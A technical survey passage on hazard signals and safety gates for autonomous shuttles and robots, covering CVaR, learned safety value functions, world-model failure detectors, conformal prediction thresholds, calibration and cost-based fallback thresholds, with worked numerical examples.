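CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ

The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the lowest cost that the outcome exceeds with a probability of at most α. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages VaR over all levels from 0 to α. CVaR equals the mean cost at α = 1 and approaches the worst-case cost as α approaches zero.

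Suppose a patch of grass may hide a ditch, so its cost is 1 with 90% probability and 11 with 10% probability, while gravel always has a cost of 3. The grass has an average cost of 2, so a planner using averages chooses it. At α = 0.2, half of the worst fifth of outcomes for the grass cost 11 and the other half cost 1, so its CVaR is 6 and a planner using CVaR chooses the gravel. The VaR of the grass at the same level is only 1, because the ditch is too rare to affect it.

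A simpler method adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average, as *ProTrav* (2026) does with terrain costs. This can penalize a path that is never worse. Suppose one path always has a cost of 10 and another has a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second path never has a higher cost, but its average plus two standard deviations is 5 + 2 × 5 = 15, so the planner would avoid it. CVaR satisfies all six of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms for a sensible risk measure, but this method breaks the one that forbids rating an option as riskier when its cost is never higher.

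Under another of the axioms, the risk of two costs together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Triest and colleagues compute CVaR for each map cell and add up the cells along a path, so their total is at least as high as the CVaR of the whole path. The two are equal if all the cells turn out badly together. The method is therefore more cautious than its stated level suggests. They also number the levels in the opposite direction, with higher levels more cautious, so engineers cannot copy a setting from one paper to another without checking.

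Cai and colleagues apply CVaR to traction instead of to the cost that results from it. Similar-looking vegetation may offer good or poor grip, so their planner simulates the robot's movement using the average of the worst traction values. It adds a separate penalty for unfamiliar ground. This separation is sensible because risking poor grip may be worth the time saved when the odds are known, but on unfamiliar ground the estimated odds are unreliable.

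CVaR only summarises the spread of costs that the network predicts. If the network predicts a narrow range of low costs for ground that hides a ditch, the worst fifth of that range is low too. Luckily, the network predicted a broad range for the traffic cones in the all-terrain vehicle's trial. CVaR also doesn't give a unit to a cost that had none. Majumdar and Pavone start by assuming that costs are in money, but costs learned by imitating a driver are not.

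### Learned safety value functions

A terrain cost rates a place, but danger also depends on whether the vehicle can still avoid that place. If the shuttle is within its stopping distance of a stopped car and has no room to steer around it, a crash is already unavoidable.

A safety value function measures this. Let ℓ(z) be positive if state z is safe and negative if it is a failure, and let z′ be the state that follows after action a. Leaving out a discount factor that helps with training, the value is

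V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

The maximum means that the vehicle takes the best available action at every step, and the minimum selects the worst moment along the way. V therefore measures how close the vehicle comes to failure even when it acts as well as it can. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The gate allows the planned action if the value of the next state stays above a small margin, and otherwise switches to the action with the highest value, so the method provides a fallback action as well as a hazard signal.

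Engineers can calculate V directly for a simple vehicle with known physics. For a robot that works from camera images, they may have to learn it inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. A value learned this way is prone to optimism, because taking the maximum over actions favours any action whose outcome the model overrates. In Seo and colleagues' example, the training data contained no cases of a car entering one forbidden area. When the model simulated a drive into that area, the car jumped to a safe place outside it, so the drive looked harmless.

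To remedy this, they treat high uncertainty as a failure. They replace ℓ(z) with the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u), where u is the ensemble's disagreement, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. They set ε by conformal prediction, which the next section explains. In 1,000 simulated trials, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| Safeguard | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
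|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Value function alone | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Value function with predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Value function with spread of average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Value function with density score | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Value function with disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Every measure of uncertainty or novelty reduced failures but left more trials unfinished. The spread of average predictions had the lowest failure rate, but its two-point lead over disagreement could be due to chance, and it left more than a quarter of the trials unfinished. Even the version with the most successes failed in a fifth of trials. Seo and colleagues note that a model can also be wrong about familiar situations, in which case the uncertainty term does not help. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues,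 2026) describes a similar divide across its field, where methods for physical hazards usually come with formal guarantees, while methods for unfamiliar situations rely heavily on tests. A safety case can use proofs about a value function only if it can also defend the model those proofs assume.

### Failure probabilities and half-hidden hazards

A world model can also supply the hazard signal without a value function. The robot uses the model to simulate its next planned actions, a classifier estimates the probability of failure in each predicted state, and the gate compares the highest probability with a threshold. This signal is easy to interpret, engineers can check it against outcomes, and it reflects the consequences of a particular plan. But it cannot account for anything the sensors don't reveal.

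*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies two ways this goes wrong. In an estimation gap, the sensors don't show whether the situation is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, they show a failure once it happens but not that it is coming. For the shuttle, black ice that looks like a wet road would be an estimation gap, and a child about to run out from behind a parked van would be a prediction gap.

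In a test of the estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials with a colour camera and a thermal camera, but failed to do so in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone. The colour-only gate tended to trip early, but its learned fallback left the pan on the hotplate because the model had not learned that lifting the pan makes it safer.

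A classifier using the colour camera's images was right about overheating 87% of the time, but mainly because most moments were safe. Since accuracy alone would have made the colour camera look adequate, Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the uncertainty about overheating each camera removed. The colour camera removed 22% and the thermal camera 80%. The shuttle's engineers could make the same comparison before choosing sensors, since it requires only recordings and labels.

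Training a new model to predict thermal images from colour ones, then running it with the colour camera alone, partly solved the problem. The model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. It had learned how to respond to the hazard but could not detect how close the hazard was.

In the prediction gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once. The researchers then adjusted each gate's threshold so that it let through about 12% of spills, and ran 50 trials with full bottles and 50 with empty ones.

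| Gate | Full bottles it allowed the arm to pour | Empty bottles it allowed the arm to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both gates came close to their target for spills, but the camera-only gate achieved its low miss rate by refusing nearly everything, because it treated full and empty bottles almost alike. The miss rate alone would not show this difference between the gates.

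### Learning when a person sees danger

Engineers can train a signal to predict danger directly, rather than measure uncertainty and hope that it tracks danger. Driving logs contain few failures to learn from, however, because safety operators step in before the robot crashes. *CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026) uses these interventions instead. Kang and Seo reasoned that an intervention comes late, because the operator judges the situation unsafe and watches it develop before taking over. Three annotators therefore watched each recording and marked the first frame at which continuing along the planned path would lead into the hazard. The system learns to predict the hazard's onset, defined as the median of the three marks.

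The training data came from a small wheeled robot at six off-road sites and contained 163 interventions and 329 minutes of normal driving. The network examines the ground along the planned path, how it has changed over the past two seconds, the whole scene, and the robot's speed and turning. It divides the next four seconds into eight intervals. For each interval b, it estimates p_b, the chance that the onset falls there given that it has not come earlier. The combined score is

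s = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₈)

This is a time-to-event model, the kind medical researchers use for survival times. Its advantage is that it can also use driving without an onset, which shows that the event had not yet happened. A conventional classifier with the same inputs detected only 9 of the 142 events in the later tests.

A running total, C, then accumulates the evidence. At each half-second step, the system compares the score with its usual level and spread in normal driving at that site, which gives a standardised score z, and updates the total:

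new C = max(0, old C + z − 3)

An alarm sounds when C reaches a threshold. A moderate rise that lasts several seconds sets off the alarm, but a brief spike fades without doing so.

Kang and Seo tested the system at five new sites, two with autonomous driving and three with a person driving remotely. They used two minutes of normal driving at each site to set every method's threshold for ten false alarms an hour. They counted a detection only if the alarm came between the onset and the intervention.

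| Site | Driving | Events | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Autonomous | 11 | 4 | 64% |
| II | Autonomous | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| III | Remote | 28 | 16 | 43% |
| IV | Remote | 13 | 4 | 69% |
| V | Remote | 40 | 21 | 48% |
| All | | 142 | 85 | 40% |

The nine other methods included terrain-roughness predictors, novelty scores and networks that predict interventions, and the best of them detected 26 events. The methods did best at Site II, where bushes and tree trunks visibly blocked the path. Elsewhere the danger often came from side slopes that looked drivable, and most of the methods detected few or none of these events. A side slope of ordinary grass can be dangerous without being novel or hard to identify.

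The lead is large, but several details make its size less certain. Kang and Seo adapted the other methods, most of which were built for different jobs. At the three remote sites, their system received the path the robot went on to take, which would not be available to a real gate. The result also depends heavily on the choice to give more weight in training to onsets where the robot was already tilting and none to those without clear tilt. With equal weights, the system detected 45 events instead of 85, mostly because detections at Site II fell from 40 to 8. The false-alarm rates of 7 to 13 an hour at individual sites are based on only 32 false alarms in about 205 minutes of normal driving.

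The 57 missed events limit how much a safety case can rely on the gate. If the shuttle's gate missed the same share, it would miss about 400 of the illustrative 1,000 real hazards a month. Even if every timely alarm led to a perfect fallback, the gate would prevent at most 60% of the crashes that would happen without it. The safety case would have to show that the shuttle is already nearly safe enough without the gate, or that another safeguard catches the hazards the gate misses. It also could not simply use the 40% average, because the miss rate ranged from 20% to 69% between sites and the shuttle's streets would have their own mix of hazards.

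Lowering the threshold would not catch all the missed hazards. Detections levelled off at about 60% at the remote sites and about 80% at Site II, however many false alarms the researchers allowed. They suggest that some kinds of hazard were too rare in the training data. They also note that the robot's low camera cannot see a ditch behind a crest until the robot reaches it, so the additional safeguard needs a different view or a different sensor. Some hazards may also be missing from the count, because an event entered the data only if a person noticed the danger and took over.

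Of the 85 detections, 64 came more than two seconds before the person took over. The other 21 left less time, which may be too little for the fallback to work.

The score s only ranks moments by danger and cannot be read as a probability, even though its formula combines eight estimated probabilities. Onsets are so rare that the researchers gave them up to 40 times the normal weight in training, which inflates the estimates. A score of 0.3 therefore does not mean that an onset follows in 30% of such cases, and engineers cannot multiply it by the severity of a crash to get the expected harm. In the safety case, they can instead report how often the complete gate, with its threshold fixed, misses hazards and raises false alarms on the shuttle's own streets.

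## Checking that the signal means what it says

Some hazard signals are meant to be probabilities, while others only rank cases by danger. To check either kind, engineers need recordings in which they know what each object really is.

### Calibration at the low end of the scale

To check the network's predicted probabilities, engineers take cases left out of training, sort them into bins by predicted probability, and count the hazards in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the observed share of hazards in each bin against the average prediction there. If the signal is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the network underestimates the danger.

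The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With N cases in total and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed share in b − average prediction in b|

This average is a poor guide for a safety gate, which works at low probabilities. Suppose the shuttle's engineers label 100,000 objects, and the 10,000 that the network rated at 0.1% contain 50 hazards instead of the predicted 10. The network understates the danger fivefold, yet this bin adds only 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.0004 to the ECE. An ECE of 0.01, which many engineers would consider good, is 25 times as large. The usual choice of ten equal bins makes the error even harder to see, because the lowest bin covers 0 to 10% and mixes objects rated at 0.1% with others rated at 9%.

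A signal can also be calibrated but useless. In the illustrative fleet, 1% of ambiguous objects are real hazards, so a network that gave every ambiguous object a hazard probability of 1% would have an ECE of zero, even though it could not distinguish a hazard such as a child from a harmless object such as a bin bag.

Engineers therefore have to examine the range near the gate's threshold separately, and hazards are scarce there. If a 0.1% rating is correct, 10,000 cases with that rating should contain about 10 hazards. Suppose they contain exactly 10. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to compute an interval around a proportion, then gives a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18% for the true rate. If the true rate were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 10 or more hazards, and at the upper end, a 2.5% chance of seeing 10 or fewer. So the true rate could be nearly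 twice the stated one even when the count matches the rating exactly.

Narrowing the interval to about 10% on either side of the estimate would take about 384 hazards, which means collecting 384,000 cases rated at 0.1%. That is almost four months of the fleet's ambiguous objects, even if the network gave them all this rating. Labelling errors also matter when hazards are this rare. If annotators wrongly mark one harmless object in a thousand as a hazard, they add about ten false hazards to the ten real ones.

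### A threshold with a bound on misses

A gate does not need calibrated probabilities if engineers know how often real hazards score below its threshold. They cannot infer this rate from a round threshold such as 0.5. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two small networks that detect fire and smoke in camera images. At a threshold of 0.5, one network missed 17.3% of the images that showed fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%.

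Conformal prediction finds the threshold from recorded hazards instead:

1. Collect n real hazards that played no part in training, and record the signal's score for each.
2. Put the scores in ascending order, s₍₁₎ ≤ s₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎.
3. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate α, and let k be the whole part of α(n + 1).
4. Set the threshold at s₍ₖ₎, so that the gate trips for any score at or above it.

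The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new hazard in with the n recorded ones would not change their statistics. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The gate misses the new hazard only if the hazard's score is below s₍ₖ₎, which puts it among the k lowest of the n + 1 scores. This happens with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α.

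With 999 recorded hazards and α = 1%, k is 10, so the engineers set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The chance of missing the next hazard is then at most 10 in 1,000. The proof uses only the order of the scores, so this bound holds whether the score is a probability, a terrain cost or an ensemble's disagreement. It also holds for a bad network, but the tenth-lowest hazard score then lies below the scores of many harmless objects, so the gate raises many false alarms.

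Sandireddy's experiment shows how quickly false alarms can increase as the target miss rate falls. He split 4,306 test images in half 200 times, set the threshold on one half and measured the errors on the other. The average miss rate met targets of 10%, 5% and 1% for both networks. The networks raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images at the 5% target and 6.7% to 21.9% at the 1% target, depending on how they combined their detections into a score. Some pictures of distant fires or thin smoke scored zero, so no useful threshold could catch them.

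Strict targets also require many recorded hazards. If α(n + 1) is less than 1, then k is zero and the gate has to trip for everything. A bound of 1% therefore requires at least 99 hazards, and a bound of 0.01% requires at least 9,999. The illustrative fleet would take ten months to collect that many, provided that someone recognises and records every one.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to driver warnings and robot grasping. They proved that this limit applies to every rule based only on the order of the scores. With T recorded hazards and a target miss rate ε, such a rule has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε. If the shuttle's engineers aimed for a 0.01% miss rate with 999 recorded hazards, their gate would trip for at least 90% of harmless objects.

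### What a single calibration set can support

The 1% bound is an average over all the sets of 999 hazards that the engineers might have collected, but they have only one set. If that set happens to contain few difficult hazards, the tenth-lowest score will be too high. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the standard formula for how the true miss rate varies from set to set, a Beta distribution. For n = 999 and k = 10, the true miss rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and about a 46% chance of exceeding 1%.

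A safety case usually needs stronger assurance than that, which engineers can get by choosing a smaller k. Setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest score (k = 5) reduces the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% to about 3%, but causes more false alarms.

The firmer guarantee also needs more data, but less than Luo and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare the ordinary conformal guarantee with a general-purpose statistical bound that would require about 15,000 hazards for a 1% target at 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation reduces this to 299. If the gate fires at the lowest of those 299 hazard scores, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of hazards. That is about three times the 99 hazards needed for the average guarantee, and seems a modest increase for a claim about the gate they have built.

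### Detectors calibrated only on successful runs

All of this depends on recorded hazards. Many robot failure detectors use recorded successes instead, and the difference is easy to overlook because the method has the same name. If engineers set a threshold near the top of the scores from successful runs, the argument about ranks limits the chance that a new successful run raises an alarm, but not the chance of a miss, because the calculation doesn't include scores from failed runs. If the shuttle's engineers calibrated its gate on harmless objects with a 1% target, they could expect at most 990 needless fallbacks a month, but the gate could still miss any number of the 1,000 real hazards.

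*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a failure detector for robots that learn from demonstrations. FIPER scores how unfamiliar the camera images are and how scattered the robot's possible next actions are, and it raises an alarm only when both scores are high. Römer and colleagues compared three ways of setting the thresholds, using 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of each real one. They say that their guarantee concerns recognising "successes as such, not failures".

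| Type of threshold | Guarantee on false alarms | Failures caught | Successful runs with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band around the average successful run | Yes | 72% | 84% |
| One constant level | Yes | 59% | 87% |
| Separate level for each moment | No | 91% | 65% |

The threshold that catches 91% of failures has no guarantee. The other two thresholds raised alarms in 13% to 16% of successful runs, above their target rates of 1% to 10%. Their guarantee covers only familiar conditions, and the tests included objects with unfamiliar sizes and positions.

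Requiring both scores to be high reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses any failure that raises only one of them. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger the alarm at the constant level, the detector caught 93% of failures and raised no alarm in 43% of successful runs. They suggest this version for tasks where a failure could endanger people.

Agia's STAC, the monitor that compares a robot's successive plans, has the same kind of false-alarm guarantee. Its threshold comes from the total inconsistency between plans in successful runs. Under that guarantee, STAC caught 99% of failures in simulated box-closing trials with erratic behaviour but fewer than half of the consistent failures described earlier. Agia acknowledges that STAC has no guarantee of detecting failures and that such a guarantee would require data from failed runs.

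Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. They trained a world model on normal runs to predict the next camera images, and used its uncertainty as the failure signal. The signal caught 95% of failures on average, but the test set contained only nine failures, and they set each threshold from only seven normal runs. With seven runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that conformal prediction can guarantee is one in eight. As a control, they put random numbers through the same calibration procedure, and these caught 26% of the failures.

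Later detectors have kept the practice. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks how objects move relative to one another and calibrates on expert demonstrations alone. The paper calls its error level approximate because it omits the small-sample correction, the "+ 1" in n + 1. With ten demonstrations and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, that omission can put the threshold at the ninth of ten ordered scores. The true false-alarm rate is then 2 in 11, or 18%.

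Calibrating on successes makes sense because, as Römer and colleagues point out, producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and the possible failures are too varied to collect in advance. But *SAFE* (2025), which describes another detector calibrated on successful runs, notes that a missed failure can be far worse than a false alarm. The shuttle's safety case depends on how often hazards are missed, so its engineers need recorded hazards. They could stage some with dummies or simulate them, but the bound would then apply to dummies and simulated children, and the engineers would still have to show that real children score no lower than these substitutes.

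### Frames, encounters and fleets

Exchangeability is a poor assumption for video frames because errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. If each child stays in view for 50 frames, 10,000 frames contain only 200 children. The lowest bound that 200 separate hazards can support is about 0.5%, compared with 0.01% for 10,000 exchangeable frames.

Engineers can avoid this by giving each encounter a single score. Ward and colleagues reduce each run to the highest value of its smoothed uncertainty, so their method requires runs to be exchangeable, but not the moments within a run. For the shuttle, engineers could use the highest score a hazard reaches while the shuttle still has room to stop, so that late alarms count as misses.

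Encounters can still be related, for example when fog affects every vehicle in town. Luo and colleagues explain that their guarantee covers each hazard separately, even if a miss on one makes a miss on the next more likely. Such correlation matters little to a driver who faces one collision in a lifetime. A 1% bound allows the illustrative fleet an average of 10 misses a month, but the fleet could have none for eleven months and 120 in a foggy November. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between misses in real driving recordings, which is encouraging, but a fleet whose vehicles share the same software and weather may behave differently.

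### Conditions that change

The recorded hazards also have to resemble future ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that changes in traffic density, visibility or social norms can invalidate a guarantee. Ward and colleagues add worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior, and acknowledge that their own method violates the formal assumption.

One way to handle changes in the data is robust conformal prediction, which *When Environments Shift* uses for planning around other road users. It makes the bound conservative enough to hold for any change up to a chosen size. That size is hard to choose, because recordings from dry summer streets, for example, don't show how different the data will be on icy roads.

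Adaptive conformal methods, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjust to changes as they happen. A version for the shuttle's gate would update the threshold t after each real hazard:

new t = old t + η × (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the gate missed the hazard and 0 if it caught it, and η is the step size. With α = 1%, each miss lowers the threshold 99 times as far as each catch raises it. In the long run, the share of misses settles near 1% even if conditions keep changing.

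This protects the long-run average but not the people the gate misses while it adapts. It also requires someone to find out about the misses. If the shuttle drives past a crouching child without touching it, nobody may record the error. The update then counts mostly catches, and the threshold slowly rises while the gate gets worse.

An out-of-distribution filter instead rejects inputs unlike the calibration data, so the threshold isn't applied to them. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) uses conformal thresholds both to classify a robot's failures and to reject unfamiliar inputs. On the shuttle, a rejected input would trigger the fallback. However, if engineers set the filter using familiar inputs, its guarantee limits how many familiar inputs it rejects, but it could still accept any number of unfamiliar ones. The filter also doesn't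 help with the child who looks like a bin bag.

### Averages over easy and hard cases

Even when nothing changes, a bound on the miss rate across all hazards can hide a high miss rate for one kind. At Sandireddy's 5% target, his two networks missed fewer than 1% of the images that showed both fire and smoke, but more than 8% of those that showed only smoke. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early-warning system would perform worst early in a fire, when a warning is most useful.

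The same could happen to the shuttle. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 illustrative hazards are easy and the gate misses 0.2% of them, while the other 100 are crouching children and it misses 8% of them. The overall miss rate is 0.98%, so the gate meets the 1% target despite its much higher miss rate for crouching children.

Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for each category, but each threshold then needs its own set of hazards. Four kinds of light and three kinds of weather make twelve categories. A 1% bound requires at least 99 hazards in each category, and collecting that many from foggy nights may take years.

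Choosing a threshold for the gate also requires identifying which category applies. A clock and a rain sensor can identify a wet night, but no sensor identifies the shape ahead as a crouching child. If the network could do that reliably, the gate would already have tripped. Separate thresholds therefore help with conditions the vehicle can measure, but much less with the kinds of object its network confuses.

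### A gate that changes what the vehicle meets

Switching on a gate changes how the vehicle drives, so the data it then collects differ from the data used to justify the gate's threshold. For example, a shuttle that slows more often encounters objects at different speeds and distances, and the people around it react to the slowing.

Tabbara and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, with one vehicle ahead and another oncoming. The car's basic controller did nothing to avoid them, and the car collided or left the road in 46% of trials. The researchers trained a safety value function V and a matching fallback controller. They let the fallback drive from each of 10,000 recorded states and measured how much V had overestimated its safety. They then used conformal prediction to calculate a margin q from those errors, chosen so that V should overestimate by more than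 q in at most 6% of cases. The gate switched to the fallback whenever V − q was zero or less.

They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting points, and tested each in 50 trials.

| Network | Margin q | Trials with a collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

The network with the widest margin had by far the most failures. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to a wide margin activating the fallback while the car is still far from danger. The fallback was trained mostly in states close to danger, so it may act unpredictably elsewhere. They concede that the car can visit different states when the gate is in use from those in the calibration data, which would violate exchangeability.

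The table alone does not establish this explanation. Since q measures how badly a network overestimates its own safety, a poor network would have both a wide margin and more crashes. Changing the margin of a single network is a better test. When Tabbara and colleagues did this, wider margins did not steadily reduce failures, though with only 50 trials per setting, chance could have strongly affected the results.

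An ensemble of the five networks switched to a fallback only when all five triggered it, and then used the network with the highest V − q. It failed in 4% of trials, close to the best single network, and engineers didn't need to know in advance which network that was. But choosing the highest of five lower bounds favours any network that is too optimistic. If each bound is wrong in at most 6% of cases, the chosen one could be wrong in up to 30%.

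The gate that triggers the fallback changes which states the vehicle visits, so engineers test the finished system on whole trajectories. They keep the gate's settings fixed, run the vehicle from new starting points and count the runs that end in failure. The data then include the states that the gate leads to, and each run counts once, however many frames it contains.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, warn against using conformal prediction for this count of unsafe runs. The method produces a set of possible outcomes, and the set "safe or unsafe" is always correct, so it can reach its stated confidence by giving that uninformative answer often enough, without limiting their rate. They recommend binomial intervals such as Clopper–Pearson instead.

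They also stress that engineers must fix the error level before seeing the data. Tabbara and colleagues' proof instead derives the level from the number of failures observed. The lower limits from their formula equal the Clopper–Pearson limits, so engineers can keep the numbers and use the Clopper–Pearson argument to justify them. The best network failed once in 50 runs, which supports a failure rate below about 9% at 95% confidence, but only if the engineers chose that network before the test. If they later retrain it or move the threshold, they have to start counting again.

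Other researchers try to carry a guarantee from one controller to the next. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the safety margin at each update:

new margin = old conformal margin + β × (largest difference between the two controllers)

The constant β limits how much a change in the controller can increase the prediction error. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) also assumes a bound on the effect of changing controllers. Engineers may be able to calculate such a bound for a machine with known physics, but for pedestrians they would have to estimate it from the behaviour they are trying to predict.

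*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers road users who react to the controller's caution. If the shuttle leaves more room, pedestrians may learn to step out in front of it. Engineers would then record different behaviour and calculate a different margin, which could change the pedestrians' behaviour again. The paper looks for a stable margin, one that remains correct after people react to it. To check such a margin in a real town, engineers would have to leave the gate unchanged while people got used to it, which could take months.

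## Setting the threshold for falling back

Even with a well-calibrated signal, engineers have to decide how much danger justifies a fallback. If the shuttle braked only for objects that were probably children, it would drive into objects with a smaller but still serious chance of being children. It would hardly move if it braked for a one-in-a-million chance. The right threshold between these extremes depends on how much harm a missed hazard does compared with an unnecessary stop.

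### Weighing the harms

Let p be the probability that the object ahead is a real hazard. Let H be the expected harm if the shuttle continues into a real hazard, r the harm left when it falls back before a real hazard, and s the harm of a needless fallback (s no longer stands for a score). Driving past a harmless object does no harm. The expected harm of each choice is then

continue: p × H

fall back: p × r + (1 − p) × s

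Falling back does less harm when the first line is larger than the second. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule

fall back when p > s / (H − r + s)

With illustrative values of s = 1 and H − r = 999, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The shuttle should therefore slow even for an object that is 99.8% likely to be a bin bag, because failing to recognise a child is much worse than a short delay.

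Only the relative sizes of the harms matter, so engineers can set the threshold without putting a price on a life. They have to judge how many needless fallbacks they would accept in exchange for one that prevents a miss, which is 999 in this example. If a lorry following closely makes a needless fallback ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 10/1,009, or about 1%. If falling back leaves as much harm as continuing, so that r = H, the threshold is 100% and the fallback is useless. A single threshold is therefore unlikely to suit every street, though each additional threshold needs its own evidence.

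A system that can choose between fallbacks needs more than one threshold. Suppose, again with illustrative values, that continuing into a hazard does 1,000 units of harm. Slowing reduces that to 200 units but does 1 unit of harm if there is no hazard, while stopping reduces it to 50 but does 20 if there is no hazard. If p is the probability of a hazard, slowing is better than continuing once p exceeds 1/801, or 0.12%. Stopping is better than slowing only when 150p > 19(1 − p), or when p is above about 11%. If stopping were the only fallback, the threshold would be 20/970, or 2.1%, so having the option to slow lets the shuttle respond to objects that are far less likely to be hazards.

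Uncertainty about p often favours falling back when the threshold is this low. The expected harms are linear in p, so only the average of its possible values matters. If four networks in an ensemble put the probability at 0.01% and the fifth puts it at 1%, the average is 0.21%, about twice the threshold. One high estimate is enough to slow the shuttle if engineers have reason to weight all five networks equally.

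The formula needs a calibrated probability. If the network's danger estimates are five times too low, the shuttle will continue past objects up to five times as dangerous as the threshold was meant to allow. If a signal only ranks objects, engineers can apply the same reasoning to counts of misses and false alarms.

### Chow's reject option and the risk-coverage curve

C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind for machines that read printed characters, in papers published in 1957 and 1970. The machine should reject a character and leave it to a person when its probability of error exceeds the harm from a rejection divided by the harm from an error. The shuttle's formula gives the same result if a fallback does equal harm whether or not the hazard is real, because then r = s and the threshold becomes s/H.

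However, copying the reject option directly would be a mistake. Chow's machine accepts any answer it is confident about, but a shuttle must also brake when it is confident it sees a child. The usual confidence settings are far too loose for driving as well. A classifier that rejects anything below 95% confidence would accept an object it rates as 98% likely to be harmless, even though the remaining 2% chance of a hazard is 20 times the illustrative threshold.

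Engineers often use a risk-coverage curve to compare such systems. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted cases it gets wrong. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. For the shuttle, accepting an object means driving on, and an error means the object was a real hazard.

Suppose engineers are choosing between two gates for the illustrative fleet, which encounters 1,000 real hazards and 99,000 harmless objects a month. Gate A catches 99% of hazards and stops for 10% of harmless objects. Gate B catches 99.9% of hazards and stops for 30% of harmless objects.

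| | No gate | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a month | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms a month | 0 | 9,900 | 29,700 |
| Coverage | 100% | 89.1% | 69.3% |
| Risk among accepted objects | 1% | 0.011% | 0.0014% |

Gate B's risk on the curve is about an eighth of gate A's, but the risk calculation excludes rejected objects, so the 29,700 needless stops appear only as lower coverage. Risk also depends on what else is on the road. If the town put out another 100,000 easily recognised bin bags, gate A's risk would halve, even though it would still miss 10 hazards a month. A safety case should therefore report misses and false alarms as counts, or per hour of driving, alongside any such curve.

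### When 2,200 extra stops are worth one miss

Gate B avoids nine misses a month and adds 19,800 needless stops, or 2,200 for each miss avoided. In terms of the harms, it is worth having only if

H − r > 2,200 × s

If a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, an illustrative value, gate A does less harm than gate B. Gate A's 10 misses and 9,900 false alarms a month add up to 10 × 999 + 9,900 = 19,890 units of harm, while gate B's one miss and 29,700 false alarms add up to 999 + 29,700 = 30,699. Both are far better than no gate, which leaves 999,000. If a miss were five times as harmful as assumed here, gate B would do much less harm than gate A.

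Counting objects gives the same answer as the formula. If the two gates use the same signal with different thresholds, the objects that only gate B stops for are 9 hazards and 19,800 harmless things. On average, each has a 0.045% chance of being a hazard, which is below the 0.1% threshold. But the first few thousand extra stops could catch most of the nine hazards, so engineers should try thresholds between the two gates before rejecting the lower one.

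Engineers can also estimate the number of extra stops more precisely than the number of misses avoided. If they tested gate B on 1,000 recorded hazards and found one miss, the upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its miss rate would be 0.56%. At that rate, gate B would miss between five and six hazards a month, and there would be about 4,500 extra stops for each miss avoided.

The choice then depends on what a fallback involves. If each needless fallback means four seconds at walking pace, the extra 19,800 would take up 22 hours of the fleet's shuttle time a month. If one missed hazard in ten ended with the shuttle hitting someone, gate B would prevent almost one such collision a month, which seems worth 22 hours of delay. But if one needless fallback in 20,000 injured a passenger or someone behind, gate B would also cause about one more injury a month. The choice would then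 depend on how serious those injuries were compared with a child being hit at 36 km/h. These rates are illustrative too.

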